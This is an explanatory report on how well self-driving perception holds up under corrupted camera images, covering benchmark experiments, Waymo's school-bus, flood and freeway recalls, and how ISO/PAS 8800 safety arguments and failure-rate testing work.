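DriveBase+ uses a vision-language model with about 8 billion weights. Before reinforcement learning, it goes through three extra passes of imitation training on the same mixture of images. During these passes, the vision-language model also adapts, through about 12 million added weights. The first two rows of the table show the effect of adding the blurred and darkened images. The comparison between DriveBase and DriveBase+ does not show this effect, because DriveBase was already trained on them.

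The "untrained" corruptions are motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and noise, which none of these models were trained on. A drop is the clean score minus the corrupted score, so lower is better. Each row is the average of two training runs with different random seeds.

| Model | Clean score | Drop, all five | Drop, trained two | Drop, untrained three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, clean images only | 91.02 | 2.03 | 2.42 | 1.77 |
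| DriveBase | 91.05 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| DriveBase-8B, same recipe with the larger model | 91.24 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Equal-update control | 91.23 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

DriveBase and DriveBase+ score too closely on clean images to separate, with a difference of 0.22 points and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.53. DriveBase+ has a clearer advantage on corrupted images. Its four runs, including those with a second seed for reinforcement learning, averaged between 90.69 and 90.84 under the five corruptions, while three DriveBase runs averaged between 89.98 and 90.32. These repeated runs are useful additional evidence because the intervals come from resampling the 136 test drives and do not include variation between training runs.

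Among the corruptions not used in training, the drop shrank most for motion blur (from 1.25 to 0.40 points), which is similar to the blur used in training. It shrank from 1.14 to 0.84 for JPEG compression and from 0.82 to 0.55 for noise. On simulated fog, rain, snow and overexposure, the average drop barely changed, from 2.41 to 2.36, and both models scored 86.02 in snow. This fits the earlier finding that augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble the training images.

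### What the visual features had to learn

DriveBase+ has a larger vision-language model than DriveBase, receives extra training and adapts its features. The last three rows of the table separate the effects of these changes. The larger model accounts for 0.36 of the 0.50-point reduction in the average drop. The equal-update control adds the same three extra passes over clean, blurred and darkened images as DriveBase+, but with frozen features. This extra training made almost no difference. Adapting the features contributed the remaining 0.11 points.

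Model size also mattered without augmentation. ReCogDrive-8B, a model of the same family trained without blurred or darkened images, lost 0.98 points on average, the same as DriveBase.

To test whether adaptation needs corrupted images, Fu and colleagues repeated the three extra passes on clean images only, once with frozen features and once with adapted ones. All four versions started from the same 8-billion-weight models, whose planners had already learned from blurred and darkened images. The table shows how much the score dropped under blur and darkness, at the strengths used in training and at greater ones.

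| Features | Images in the extra passes | Drop at training strength | Drop at greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Clean | 0.52 | 1.93 |
| Frozen | Clean and corrupted (equal-update control) | 0.48 | 1.97 |
| Adapted | Clean | 0.65 | 2.27 |
| Adapted | Clean and corrupted (DriveBase+) | 0.31 | 1.31 |

At greater strength, adapting the features on clean images increased the drop by 0.33 points, while adapting them on the mixture reduced it by 0.66. The difference between these effects is 0.99 points (interval 0.75 to 1.24), and a second reinforcement learning seed gave a similar result. Neither the extra training nor the adaptation was enough by itself, so Fu and colleagues conclude that the features the planner receives have to be trained on the corruptions.

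They also checked two other explanations. A model could appear robust because it hardly uses the camera, but DriveBase+ lost 38.3 points when they replaced the image with uniform grey, slightly more than the control's 37.7. Adaptation on the mixture could also have made corruption move the features less, but it reduced this movement by only 3.7% for blur and 5.1% for darkness.

DriveBase's planner learned a lot from corrupted images while its features stayed frozen. The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a planner which has already had this training gains little from more of it unless the features change too. Adaptation also helped only with blur and darkness. Under stronger motion blur, compression and noise, DriveBase+ and the control were nearly equal, with drops of 1.74 and 1.80.

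When Fu and colleagues added those three corruptions to the extra passes, the drop under stronger versions of the same corruptions was 0.46 points smaller with adapted features than with frozen ones. The drop in simulated weather was also 0.23 points smaller, although the training images still contained no weather effects. Training on a broader mixture of corruptions may therefore improve robustness slightly more under conditions absent from the training images.

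### How much half a point means

The average score can fall by half a point because every plan makes slightly less progress, or because one plan in 200 (about 61 of the 12,146 scenes in this test set) drops from a perfect score to zero. A carmaker would care far more about the second case, but the average is the same in both.

The half-point gain is larger than the noise. Repeating the evaluation of DriveBase+ with different random samples changed its score by at most 0.08 points. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of the average corrupted score was between 0.07 and 0.17. The 0.11-point gain from feature adaptation is about as large as this variation, so the results at greater strength are better evidence for adaptation.

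Strong corruption also makes the practical benefit easier to see. Under the heavier blur, 7.8% of ReCogDrive-8B's plans scored zero, compared with 4.7% for DriveBase+. But about 3.3% of the plans sampled from one DriveBase+ run scored zero even on clean images, roughly half of them because of a collision, so eliminating the remaining 0.48-point drop would not fix these failures.

Half a point is also small compared with the uncertainty about how well PDMS predicts closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared PDMS with results from a simulator in which other vehicles react. Across eight driving models, the rank correlation was 0.90 for the full PDMS but 0.45 for its collision term alone. SafeDrive scored 3.0 points higher than another model in PDMS but 7.1 points lower in the simulator, which penalises driving too slowly.

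Reinforcement learning also rewards the model for nearly the same things that PDMS measures. A newer version of the score adds checks, including whether consecutive plans agree. DriveBase's score on that version fell from 86.8 to 81.1 during reinforcement learning, while its PDMS rose.

Averages over whole images can hide the most dangerous cases. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, selected recorded scenes with a road user in the car's path and simulated dirt on the lens. With clean images, 16.1% of the plans from a model called AutoVLA would have led to a collision. When the dirt covered the road user, the rate rose to 20.9%. When it covered the far side of the image, the rate was 16.9%, which was not a clear change. Of the plans that collided only when the dirt covered the road user, 92.3% took the car further than the plan made from the clean images.

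The measured effect of fog also depends on the choice of scenes. In Fu and colleagues' test, simulated fog lowered the PDMS of another model, Qwen-Drive, by only 1.5 points. On Guo and Song's main set of scenes, it raised Qwen-Drive's planned-collision rate by 8.7 percentage points, but on a second set of 599 scenes it had no effect. Guo and Song did not test DriveBase+, so the effect of a hidden road user on its plans is unknown. Fu and colleagues leave interactive driving and naturally degraded images to later work.

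### Predicting the scene from earlier frames

Clear earlier frames can help when the current one is corrupted. In Guo and Song's test, strong glare over the road user raised AutoVLA's collision rate to 20.9% when it affected all four input frames. When the glare affected only the last frame, the rate was 16.6%, close to normal.

*RESBev*, from March 2026, builds this idea into perception. It works with networks that combine six camera images into a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of features that represents the surroundings from above. At each moment, it goes through three steps:

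1. A predictor takes the previous map and the car's movement since then, and estimates the current map, $f_{\text{pred}}$.
2. The original network builds a map, $f_{\text{corrupt}}$, from the current images, which may be corrupted.
3. A second module, $A$, looks in that map for information that fits the prediction, and adds it:

$$f_{\text{rec}}=f_{\text{pred}}+\alpha\,A(f_{\text{pred}},f_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

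The learned factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the current images contribute. Training always corrupts the current images and sometimes corrupts the previous ones. The target is the map the network would have built from clean images.

The training corruptions were two gradient-based attacks, fog, excessive brightness and lost frames. The five corruptions held back for testing, all computer-generated, were a different attack, snow, failed cameras, noise and darkness. The table shows intersection over union for vehicles, averaged over three severity levels.

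| Network | Clean, with RESBev | Seen, without | Seen, with | Unseen, without | Unseen, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.3 | 10.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 28.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.9 | 15.5 | 32.8 | 16.0 | 33.1 |
| GaussianLSS | 43.1 | 16.1 | 31.6 | 14.0 | 31.7 |
| BEVFormer | 47.0 | 23.4 | 38.8 | 24.6 | 39.5 |

RESBev raised scores by 15 to 19 points on the seen corruptions and by 15 to 20 on the unseen ones, so the gain carried over almost completely. The remaining loss varied a lot between networks. LSS came close to its score on clean images, while SimpleBEV stayed about 23 points below its own.

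Such complete transfer is unusual. It probably occurs because RESBev relies mostly on its prediction. The predictor alone, without the current images, reached 26.7 of LSS's 29.0 points on the seen corruptions. As simulated snow got heavier, the score fell from 17.7 to 4.8 for LSS alone, but only from 28.4 to 28.3 for LSS with RESBev. LSS with RESBev also scored 28.3 with four of the six cameras black. If the current images contribute little, it makes little difference which corruption affects them. The transfer is therefore weak evidence that a network trained on fog has learned to recognise vehicles in snow.

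RESBev must get some information from corrupted images rather than just copying a recent clean frame, because LSS's score with RESBev fell only from 28.4 to 27.9 over 50 consecutive foggy frames.

The hardest case for this approach is a road user who has just come into view. *RESBev* acknowledges that the predictor cannot foresee a car that suddenly enters the scene, and relies on the second module to add it from the current images. An average score over all vehicles tests this poorly, because most of them were probably visible a moment earlier. A separate score for vehicles that first appear in a corrupted frame would be more informative, followed by a test of whether the planned path avoids them.

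## Waymo and stopped school buses

In one of the best-documented failures of self-driving cars, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin during the 2025–26 school year. Waymo changed its software and later recorded school buses in Austin, but more violations followed. Waymo attributed the early violations to a conflict between two driving rules, and in one later case a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. The public record does not show whether Waymo trained any network on the recordings, so the later violations are not evidence that new training data failed to fix a perception problem.

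### From the first violations to the recall

While children get on or off, a US school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped while these signals are active.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street on the bus's right. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

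In a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district (Austin ISD) listed 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November, about 1.5 a week. In one case, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road for about four hours every morning and four every afternoon until it had a better fix.

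Waymo filed a recall on 10 December covering 3,067 vehicles. It owns the whole fleet and had already installed new software between 5 and 17 November, so no car had to go to a garage. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) links 12 traffic citations to the problem, all from 25 September to 14 November, and reports no collisions. Since the installation took until 17 November, some or all of the five violations in the district's letter may have involved cars without the new software.

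Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board reviewed how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall report gives no rate for human drivers or for Waymo's cars, so readers cannot check the comparison.

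### Recording buses in Austin

In early or mid-December (accounts differ), the Austin district supplied school buses and a parking lot so that Waymo could record the buses' lights and stop arms, according to STN, a school transport trade publication. This was a sensible way to collect examples of a known hazard, but at least four more violations were reported by mid-January.

Four violations are too few to show whether anything had changed. At the autumn rate of 1.5 a week, and leaving out two weeks of holiday, Waymo's cars would have committed about six violations between the recordings and mid-January if Waymo made the recordings in early December, or about four if it made them in the middle of the month. So even if the count of four is complete and all of them came after the recordings, the rate may have fallen by a third or not at all.

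It was also too early in mid-January to judge any retraining, because a network trained on the December recordings may not have been in any car yet. Engineers first have to label the recordings, train the network on them, test it and install it. In the autumn, Waymo took 18 days to install an urgent software change in every car after deciding to release it, even though its engineers had already developed the change.

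It is also unclear whether the recordings entered the training data. Waymo could have used them only to test its existing networks or build simulated scenes. The January violations therefore cannot prove that retraining fails.

### What failed

To handle a stopped school bus correctly, a car has to recognise the bus and its signals, and its driving rules have to keep it stationary until the signals are off. In uncertain cases, the car can request help from a remote worker. Better training images mainly help with recognition, so they are less likely to fix a fault in the driving rules or the remote help.

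Waymo's recall report traces the problem to a rule that its cars should not hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. The rule had not caused the problem before the software release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the path. The fix gives staying stopped for the bus priority over clearing the path.

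The cars in this account had stopped or were stopping for the bus, so they had presumably recognised it. A detector better at finding stop arms in fog or at night would probably have made little difference. Testing the detector alone would also have missed the fault, which appeared only when the new predictions interacted with an old rule.

Training could still have played a part. Waymo does not describe the prediction method, which may be a neural network. The November release also contained other, unspecified improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which may have included better recognition.

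The best-documented later case, which went wrong in a different way, happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus facing the other way. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, the car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

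Recognition was probably part of the problem, since the car would have had no obvious reason to query the worker if it had identified the signals with high confidence. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road, so the bad weather and darkness in the benchmarks can't explain the low confidence. That low confidence did no harm while the car stood still, and the violation occurred because the worker gave a wrong answer and the system acted on it. A better network might have made the query unnecessary, but Waymo could also have prevented the violation by requiring a second check before a car passes anything that might be a school bus.

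Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. This makes Waymo's comparison with human drivers easier to understand. When the NTSB published its preliminary report, it had not yet determined a probable cause and was also investigating similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

### Most of the incidents came after the fix

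On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to investigate whether the 2025 fix was adequate. NHTSA had identified many incidents in its first investigation, and most of them happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This is strong evidence that the fix did not end the violations, but much weaker evidence that it had no effect, because the period after the fix was far longer than the period before it. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September 2025, eight weeks before the installation was complete. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those eight weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.5 to 1. If the cars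 also encountered more school buses each week, the rate per encounter would have fallen further.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real numbers. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing withholds the total as confidential. The published counts also measure different things. The Austin district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, while NHTSA's filing lists eight citations from Austin and Waymo's recall report mentions 12 citations in all.

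Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is compatible with NHTSA's finding, because most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. Violations could also have occurred since March without citations, because somebody has to record a violation and issue a ticket. The first event in Waymo's chronology, for example, did not lead to a citation.

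Still, schools were open for several months between March and November, and in autumn 2025 the Austin district alone had recorded more than one violation a week. If Waymo's statement is accurate, its cars have probably improved. But the statement does not identify the cause, which could include a retrained network, a stricter rule or better instructions for remote workers.

### Floods, closed lanes and smoke

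Waymo filed more recalls in 2026, as did Zoox, a robotaxi company with a much smaller fleet. The table compares what went wrong and how the companies responded.

| Recall | What went wrong | Change to the software | Restriction on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | The car moved off to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Staying stopped takes priority | None listed |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | The car detected the water but only slowed down | Still in development when Waymo filed the recall | No driving where and when the flood risk is high |
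| Freeway construction zones, mid-2026 | The car missed the zone or gave other hazards priority | Better recognition, different priorities, lower speed | Limits on freeway driving until late June |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox), July 2026 | The software could fail to detect the smoke | Better detection and response | Cars kept away from fires |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | The car entered a closed lane and kept driving | Still in development | No freeway driving |
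| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | The car did not keep following an officer's signals | Better response to manual signals | None listed |

The flood recall concerned a fault in how Waymo's cars responded to water they had detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but slowed down and kept driving. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault affected software going back to March 2022. Waymo restricted driving on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but required an amended report describing the final one.

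Such a restriction narrows the operational design domain. It can take effect within hours, while retraining takes much longer, and it protects passengers even if the network has not improved. It also makes the network harder to assess from road data. If the cars have fewer problems with floods afterwards, it is probably because they no longer drive where floods are expected.

The construction-zone recall involved both recognition and priorities. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving and then made changes meant to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to wrong priorities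 "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, without separating the two.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and installed new software between 16 and 29 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them higher among freeway hazards, and slowed the car when the software detected a possible zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote workers help more. If the incidents had stopped, outsiders could not have known which change was responsible.

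The incidents continued. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the hard shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then paused freeway driving nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had been using freeways in five of its 13 areas. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

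These incidents are more relevant to retraining than the school bus case, because Waymo explicitly said that the June update improved recognition. The improvement was evidently not enough to keep the cars out of closed lanes. But Waymo did not say whether the improvement came from new training data, and the cars may have recognised some of the autumn closures and entered anyway. The number of incidents is also hard to compare with the 13 in spring without knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period.

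The second November recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view. The car then has to remember an instruction it can no longer see, much as some commercial cars remember traffic signs. Waymo had completed the software update by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

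The Zoox recall most closely resembles the fog and snow experiments. On 20 June 2026, heavy smoke hid a fire scene that had no cones around it. An empty Zoox car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it backed out. Zoox added to its existing measures for keeping cars away from fires, and on 15 July it released software with better smoke detection to all 105 vehicles.

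Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) does not mention whether it trained the system on real or simulated images of smoke. Zoox had found only one such event in its records, so even several months without another would be little evidence that the update worked.

None of the four recall reports on buses, floods, construction zones and smoke mentions retraining. A "software update" could contain new network weights, new rules written by programmers, or both. The reports describe driving restrictions much more clearly, probably because a regulator can easily check whether a car still drives on freeways.

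### A good crash record

These failures occurred in fleets that may still be safer than human drivers overall. Fortune reported in November 2026 (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*) that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Rivers also cites Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

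The 82% figure is compatible with the recalls because a crash rate does not capture dangerous driving that causes no collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour in the school bus recall or from the closed-lane incidents in autumn. Passing a stopped school bus is still dangerous, because whether a child is hit depends on where the children happen to be.

A fleet total is also a poor way to judge the effect of a single change in training. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 180, a reduction of 82%. If retraining one network prevented two crashes, Waymo would have had 182 without it, a reduction of 81.8%. That difference would be too small to detect, given the uncertainty about how many crashes human drivers would have had.

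The total also averages over many changes. Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, so well over half of the miles in the analysis probably came from the following year. During that year, Waymo introduced the school bus fault and released a fix for it, restricted driving in areas at risk of flooding, and twice limited freeway driving. The total also reflects the sensors, maps, planning software and remote workers, any of which could have made the cars safer without a better-trained detector.

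### What before-and-after data would need

The most useful number would be illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, calculated separately for each software version. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the data this requires. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which software version was running in each incident, and what changes Waymo had made and when. It also requested video of every incident and asked how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses and what part remote workers had played. The public documents do not include Waymo's answers.

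Even this rate could understate the effect of retraining. In a hypothetical 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses, a conflict between rules causes 20 illegal passes. In another 100 encounters, the car is unsure about the signals and asks a remote worker, who wrongly answers "No" in 2% of cases, causing two more illegal passes. If retraining halves the number of uncertain encounters, illegal passes fall only from 22 to 21, although the network has become much better at recognising the signals. Fixing the rules without retraining the network would reduce them to 2.

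Waymo could measure the network directly by running the old and new versions on the same recorded encounters and counting how often each misses an active signal. The recordings should come from buses and places that Waymo did not use in training. The test would use real sensor data and could compare two networks that differ only in their training images.

Waymo would still need road data to find out whether a better network leads to fewer illegal passes. It could install the new network in a randomly chosen half of the fleet, keep everything else the same, including the rules and the instructions for remote workers, and compare the two halves over the same weeks of the school year. The November 2025 installation came close to this, because for 12 days some cars had the new software and others did not. But that release changed several things at once, and 12 days may have included too few violations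 to show a difference. Waymo also had a good reason not to leave half the fleet without the fix for longer, because the fault could kill a child.

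## What a safety standard lets these measures prove

A carmaker has to argue that a car is safe enough before selling it, because it cannot wait for years of road data. Since December 2024, the specification ISO/PAS 8800 has described how to build such an argument for the AI in road vehicles. Its guidance covers training measures and data preparation, but a record that engineers used them shows only that they followed a sound method. Engineers need a very large number of tests to support the separate claim that the trained network misses few enough pedestrians.

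### Faults, weak performance and AI

ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults, such as a damaged camera chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault because the system does not perform well enough. If a camera and network work as designed but miss a pedestrian in fog, the hazard falls under ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues explain that this standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles in the field for new risks. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks.

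ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI parts of a vehicle. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a step below a full International Standard. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a battery-charge estimator, but notes that systems with complex sensors also need ISO 21448. A pedestrian detector therefore comes under all three.

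ISO/PAS 8800 adds a dataset safety analysis, which examines how shortcomings in the data could make the system unsafe. It also adds guidance on training, including robust learning methods, which make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) matches safety measures to a 2023 draft, which ISO later rearranged, so its clause numbers may be out of date.

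| Subject | 2023 draft | Published edition |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset safety analysis | 8.4.3 | 11.4.3 |
| Training safety measures | 7.6.4 | Annex G |
| Robust learning | 7.6.4.2 | Annex G |
| Structure of the safety argument | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Safety measures during operation | 12.5 | 14.6 |

In ISO's draft of August 2024, G.4.2 covers robust learning and G.4.9 covers data augmentation. The published contents list has no subheadings for Annex G, so these two numbers need checking against the full text before they are cited. The annex is "informative", meaning it offers guidance and sets no requirements, so a carmaker can presumably conform without using any particular regulariser.

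### Process evidence and product evidence

Process evidence shows that a team used a sound method, such as training on foggy images and checking the labels. Product evidence shows that the network, with its final weights, meets its target.

Showing that a regulariser was used provides only process evidence, because the training record looks the same whether the regulariser helped or did harm. A safety case could have listed label smoothing as a robustness measure for the traffic-sign networks that label smoothing made worse. Comparing the network with and without the regulariser gives better evidence, since it shows whether the regulariser worked for that network. But even a large improvement can fall short of the target. The detector trained on repainted images still lost more than half its score on corrupted street scenes.

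*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) lists conditions for good evidence. The method that produces the evidence must measure what the argument needs, be known to work, and be applied correctly. Evidence for a performance claim also needs suitable metrics, enough data for statistical significance, and representative test data. A training record meets none of these three additional conditions.

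ISO 26262 recommends software development methods according to how serious the hazard is, and sets no failure rate for software. Evidence that developers followed these methods is more convincing for ordinary software than for a neural network, because reviewers can compare a program's code with its specification line by line but cannot do this with millions of weights.

In October 2026, the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified that Mobileye's process for developing automatic emergency braking complies with ISO 21448, according to Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026). An audit like this gives a carmaker good reason to trust the supplier's methods, but it does not measure how often the system misses a pedestrian in fog.

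ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a pass/fail threshold for safety. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed process or product requirements that would achieve an acceptably low risk for every use of AI. Each project has to make its own safety argument, and the hazard analysis behind its targets comes from outside the specification. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper argues that this has not been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

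### A safety argument for a pedestrian in fog

In this example, whose figures are all hypothetical, a car drives itself at up to 50 km/h in fog, and the hazard is that it misses a pedestrian in its path. At 50 km/h, the car covers about 14 metres per second. If the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 26 metres to stop. Detecting the pedestrian at 40 metres leaves about a second to confirm the detection over several frames.

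The engineers decide that the whole system may miss at most one pedestrian in a million encounters. They allow the camera network one miss in 1,000 encounters, and require a second sensor, such as a radar, to detect at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians that the network misses.

A list of safety concerns from Bosch can help identify the weak points in this argument. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) listed nine concerns, and Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen in 2024. Each concern is an underlying source of weakness in a network. A triggering condition, such as fog, can turn that weakness into a wrong output, which may make the car behave dangerously.

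| Step | Claim | Evidence | Bosch concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Detection at 40 metres is early enough | Hazard analysis and braking calculation | Nobody can specify the operational design domain in full detail |
| Training measure | The network learned from suitable foggy images | Records of data and settings | Augmentation unlike real fog; side effects of training choices |
| Test | The camera network misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 | Real foggy encounters | Test data unlike the road; overlap between training and test data |
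| Remaining error | The misses do not fall mainly on one group or situation | Review of every miss | Biased data; rare cases; averages that ignore danger |
| Runtime safeguard | The second sensor catches all but one in 1,000 of the camera's misses | Tests on those misses | Unreliable confidence values; changes in the world over time |

Suppose the engineers train on simulated fog and then test on 3,000 new images from the same simulation, and the network misses nobody. The training step still correctly describes what they did, but the test step fails because the images show simulated fog and the claim is about real fog. The later steps rely on the test result, so they fail too. If the network misses one pedestrian in 20 in real fog, and the second sensor works as planned, the system misses one in 20,000, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

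Abrecht and colleagues call this problem domain mismatch. A mismatch in the training data alone is less dangerous because a test in real fog would expose it, but a test whose data have the same mismatch would not. Willers and colleagues therefore require evidence that synthetic test data are valid for the real world, even if the images look realistic to people.

Real test images can also overstate performance if they resemble the training images. Willers and colleagues recommend recording the two sets on different days and in different places, and never splitting the frames of one video between them.

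The review of remaining errors needs to count pedestrians missed for several frames in a row rather than missed bounding boxes. Willers and colleagues point out that missing someone 500 metres away is unlikely to matter when the car is travelling at 30 km/h. An acceptable average can also hide a serious weakness. If one pedestrian in 500 uses a wheelchair and the network misses half of these wheelchair users, this adds only one miss per 1,000 pedestrians.

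The safeguard step depends on how often the sensors fail together. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van may be hidden from both. If the camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the second sensor misses one in 50 of those, the system misses one in 50,000, even if the second sensor almost never fails in ordinary encounters.

### Three million encounters

If the failure rate is $p$ per encounter and encounters are independent, the chance of $n$ encounters without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, testers need enough encounters that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

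$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about three million, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A fleet of 100 test cars, each meeting 20 pedestrians in its path on a foggy day, would need 1,500 foggy days to reach three million encounters.

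Frames that show the same pedestrian are not independent, so three million frames cannot replace three million encounters, even though a camera recording 30 frames per second produces them in about 28 hours. The encounters must also come from the conditions that the claim covers. If only 1% of three million encounters happen in fog, those 30,000 can show at best that the failure rate in fog is below one in 10,000.

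Dividing the target between two sensors still requires about three million encounters. The camera network needs only 3,000, but showing that the second sensor catches all but one in 1,000 of the camera's misses takes about 3,000 such misses. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting them takes about three million encounters. Engineers can save time by staging difficult scenes, but then they have to argue that these scenes resemble the misses that would occur on the road.

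### After retraining

Retraining changes the weights, so the old network's test results do not carry over to the new one. Even a small update could introduce a new failure. Clause 14.8.3 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers retraining together with renewed validation, approval and deployment. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that, under the specification, work on the safety argument continues throughout the system's life.

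Engineers can run the new network on recordings of the old encounters instead of driving the full distance again, provided that the sensors have not changed. The failure rate they can demonstrate depends on how many encounters they kept. If they stored 300,000 of the three million, a test with no failures shows a failure rate below one in 100,000. They also have to exclude any encounter that they used for retraining. This is awkward for methods that add a detector's failures to its training data, because those failures are the cases that the engineers would most like to test again.

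Repeated attempts weaken the evidence further. A network that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If a team trains 20 such networks and tests each on new encounters, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A safety case should therefore report how many versions the team tested, including the ones that failed.

### How much the training can carry

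In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), who work at Volkswagen and the supplier Valeo, count adversarial training and data augmentation among the safety mechanisms that an assurance case should include. This agrees with Schwalbe and Schels's recommendation of the same year. Sämann and colleagues want better training to reduce a network's errors and safeguards elsewhere in the car to stop the remaining errors from becoming failures.

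The fog example supports their view that training is necessary. If the camera network missed one pedestrian in 20, the second sensor would have to detect all but one in 50,000 of the pedestrians it missed to meet the target, and few engineers would want to rely on that.

Others put more emphasis on the rest of the system. Mirzarazi and colleagues recommend plausibility checks, safe behaviour when data are degraded, and combining radar with cameras, which they expect to drastically reduce the risk of misclassification. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks the AI's behaviour against formal rules while the car is driving. Engineers can verify such rules more easily than a network's weights. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises earlier assurance methods for concentrating on development and giving too little attention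 to monitoring in operation.

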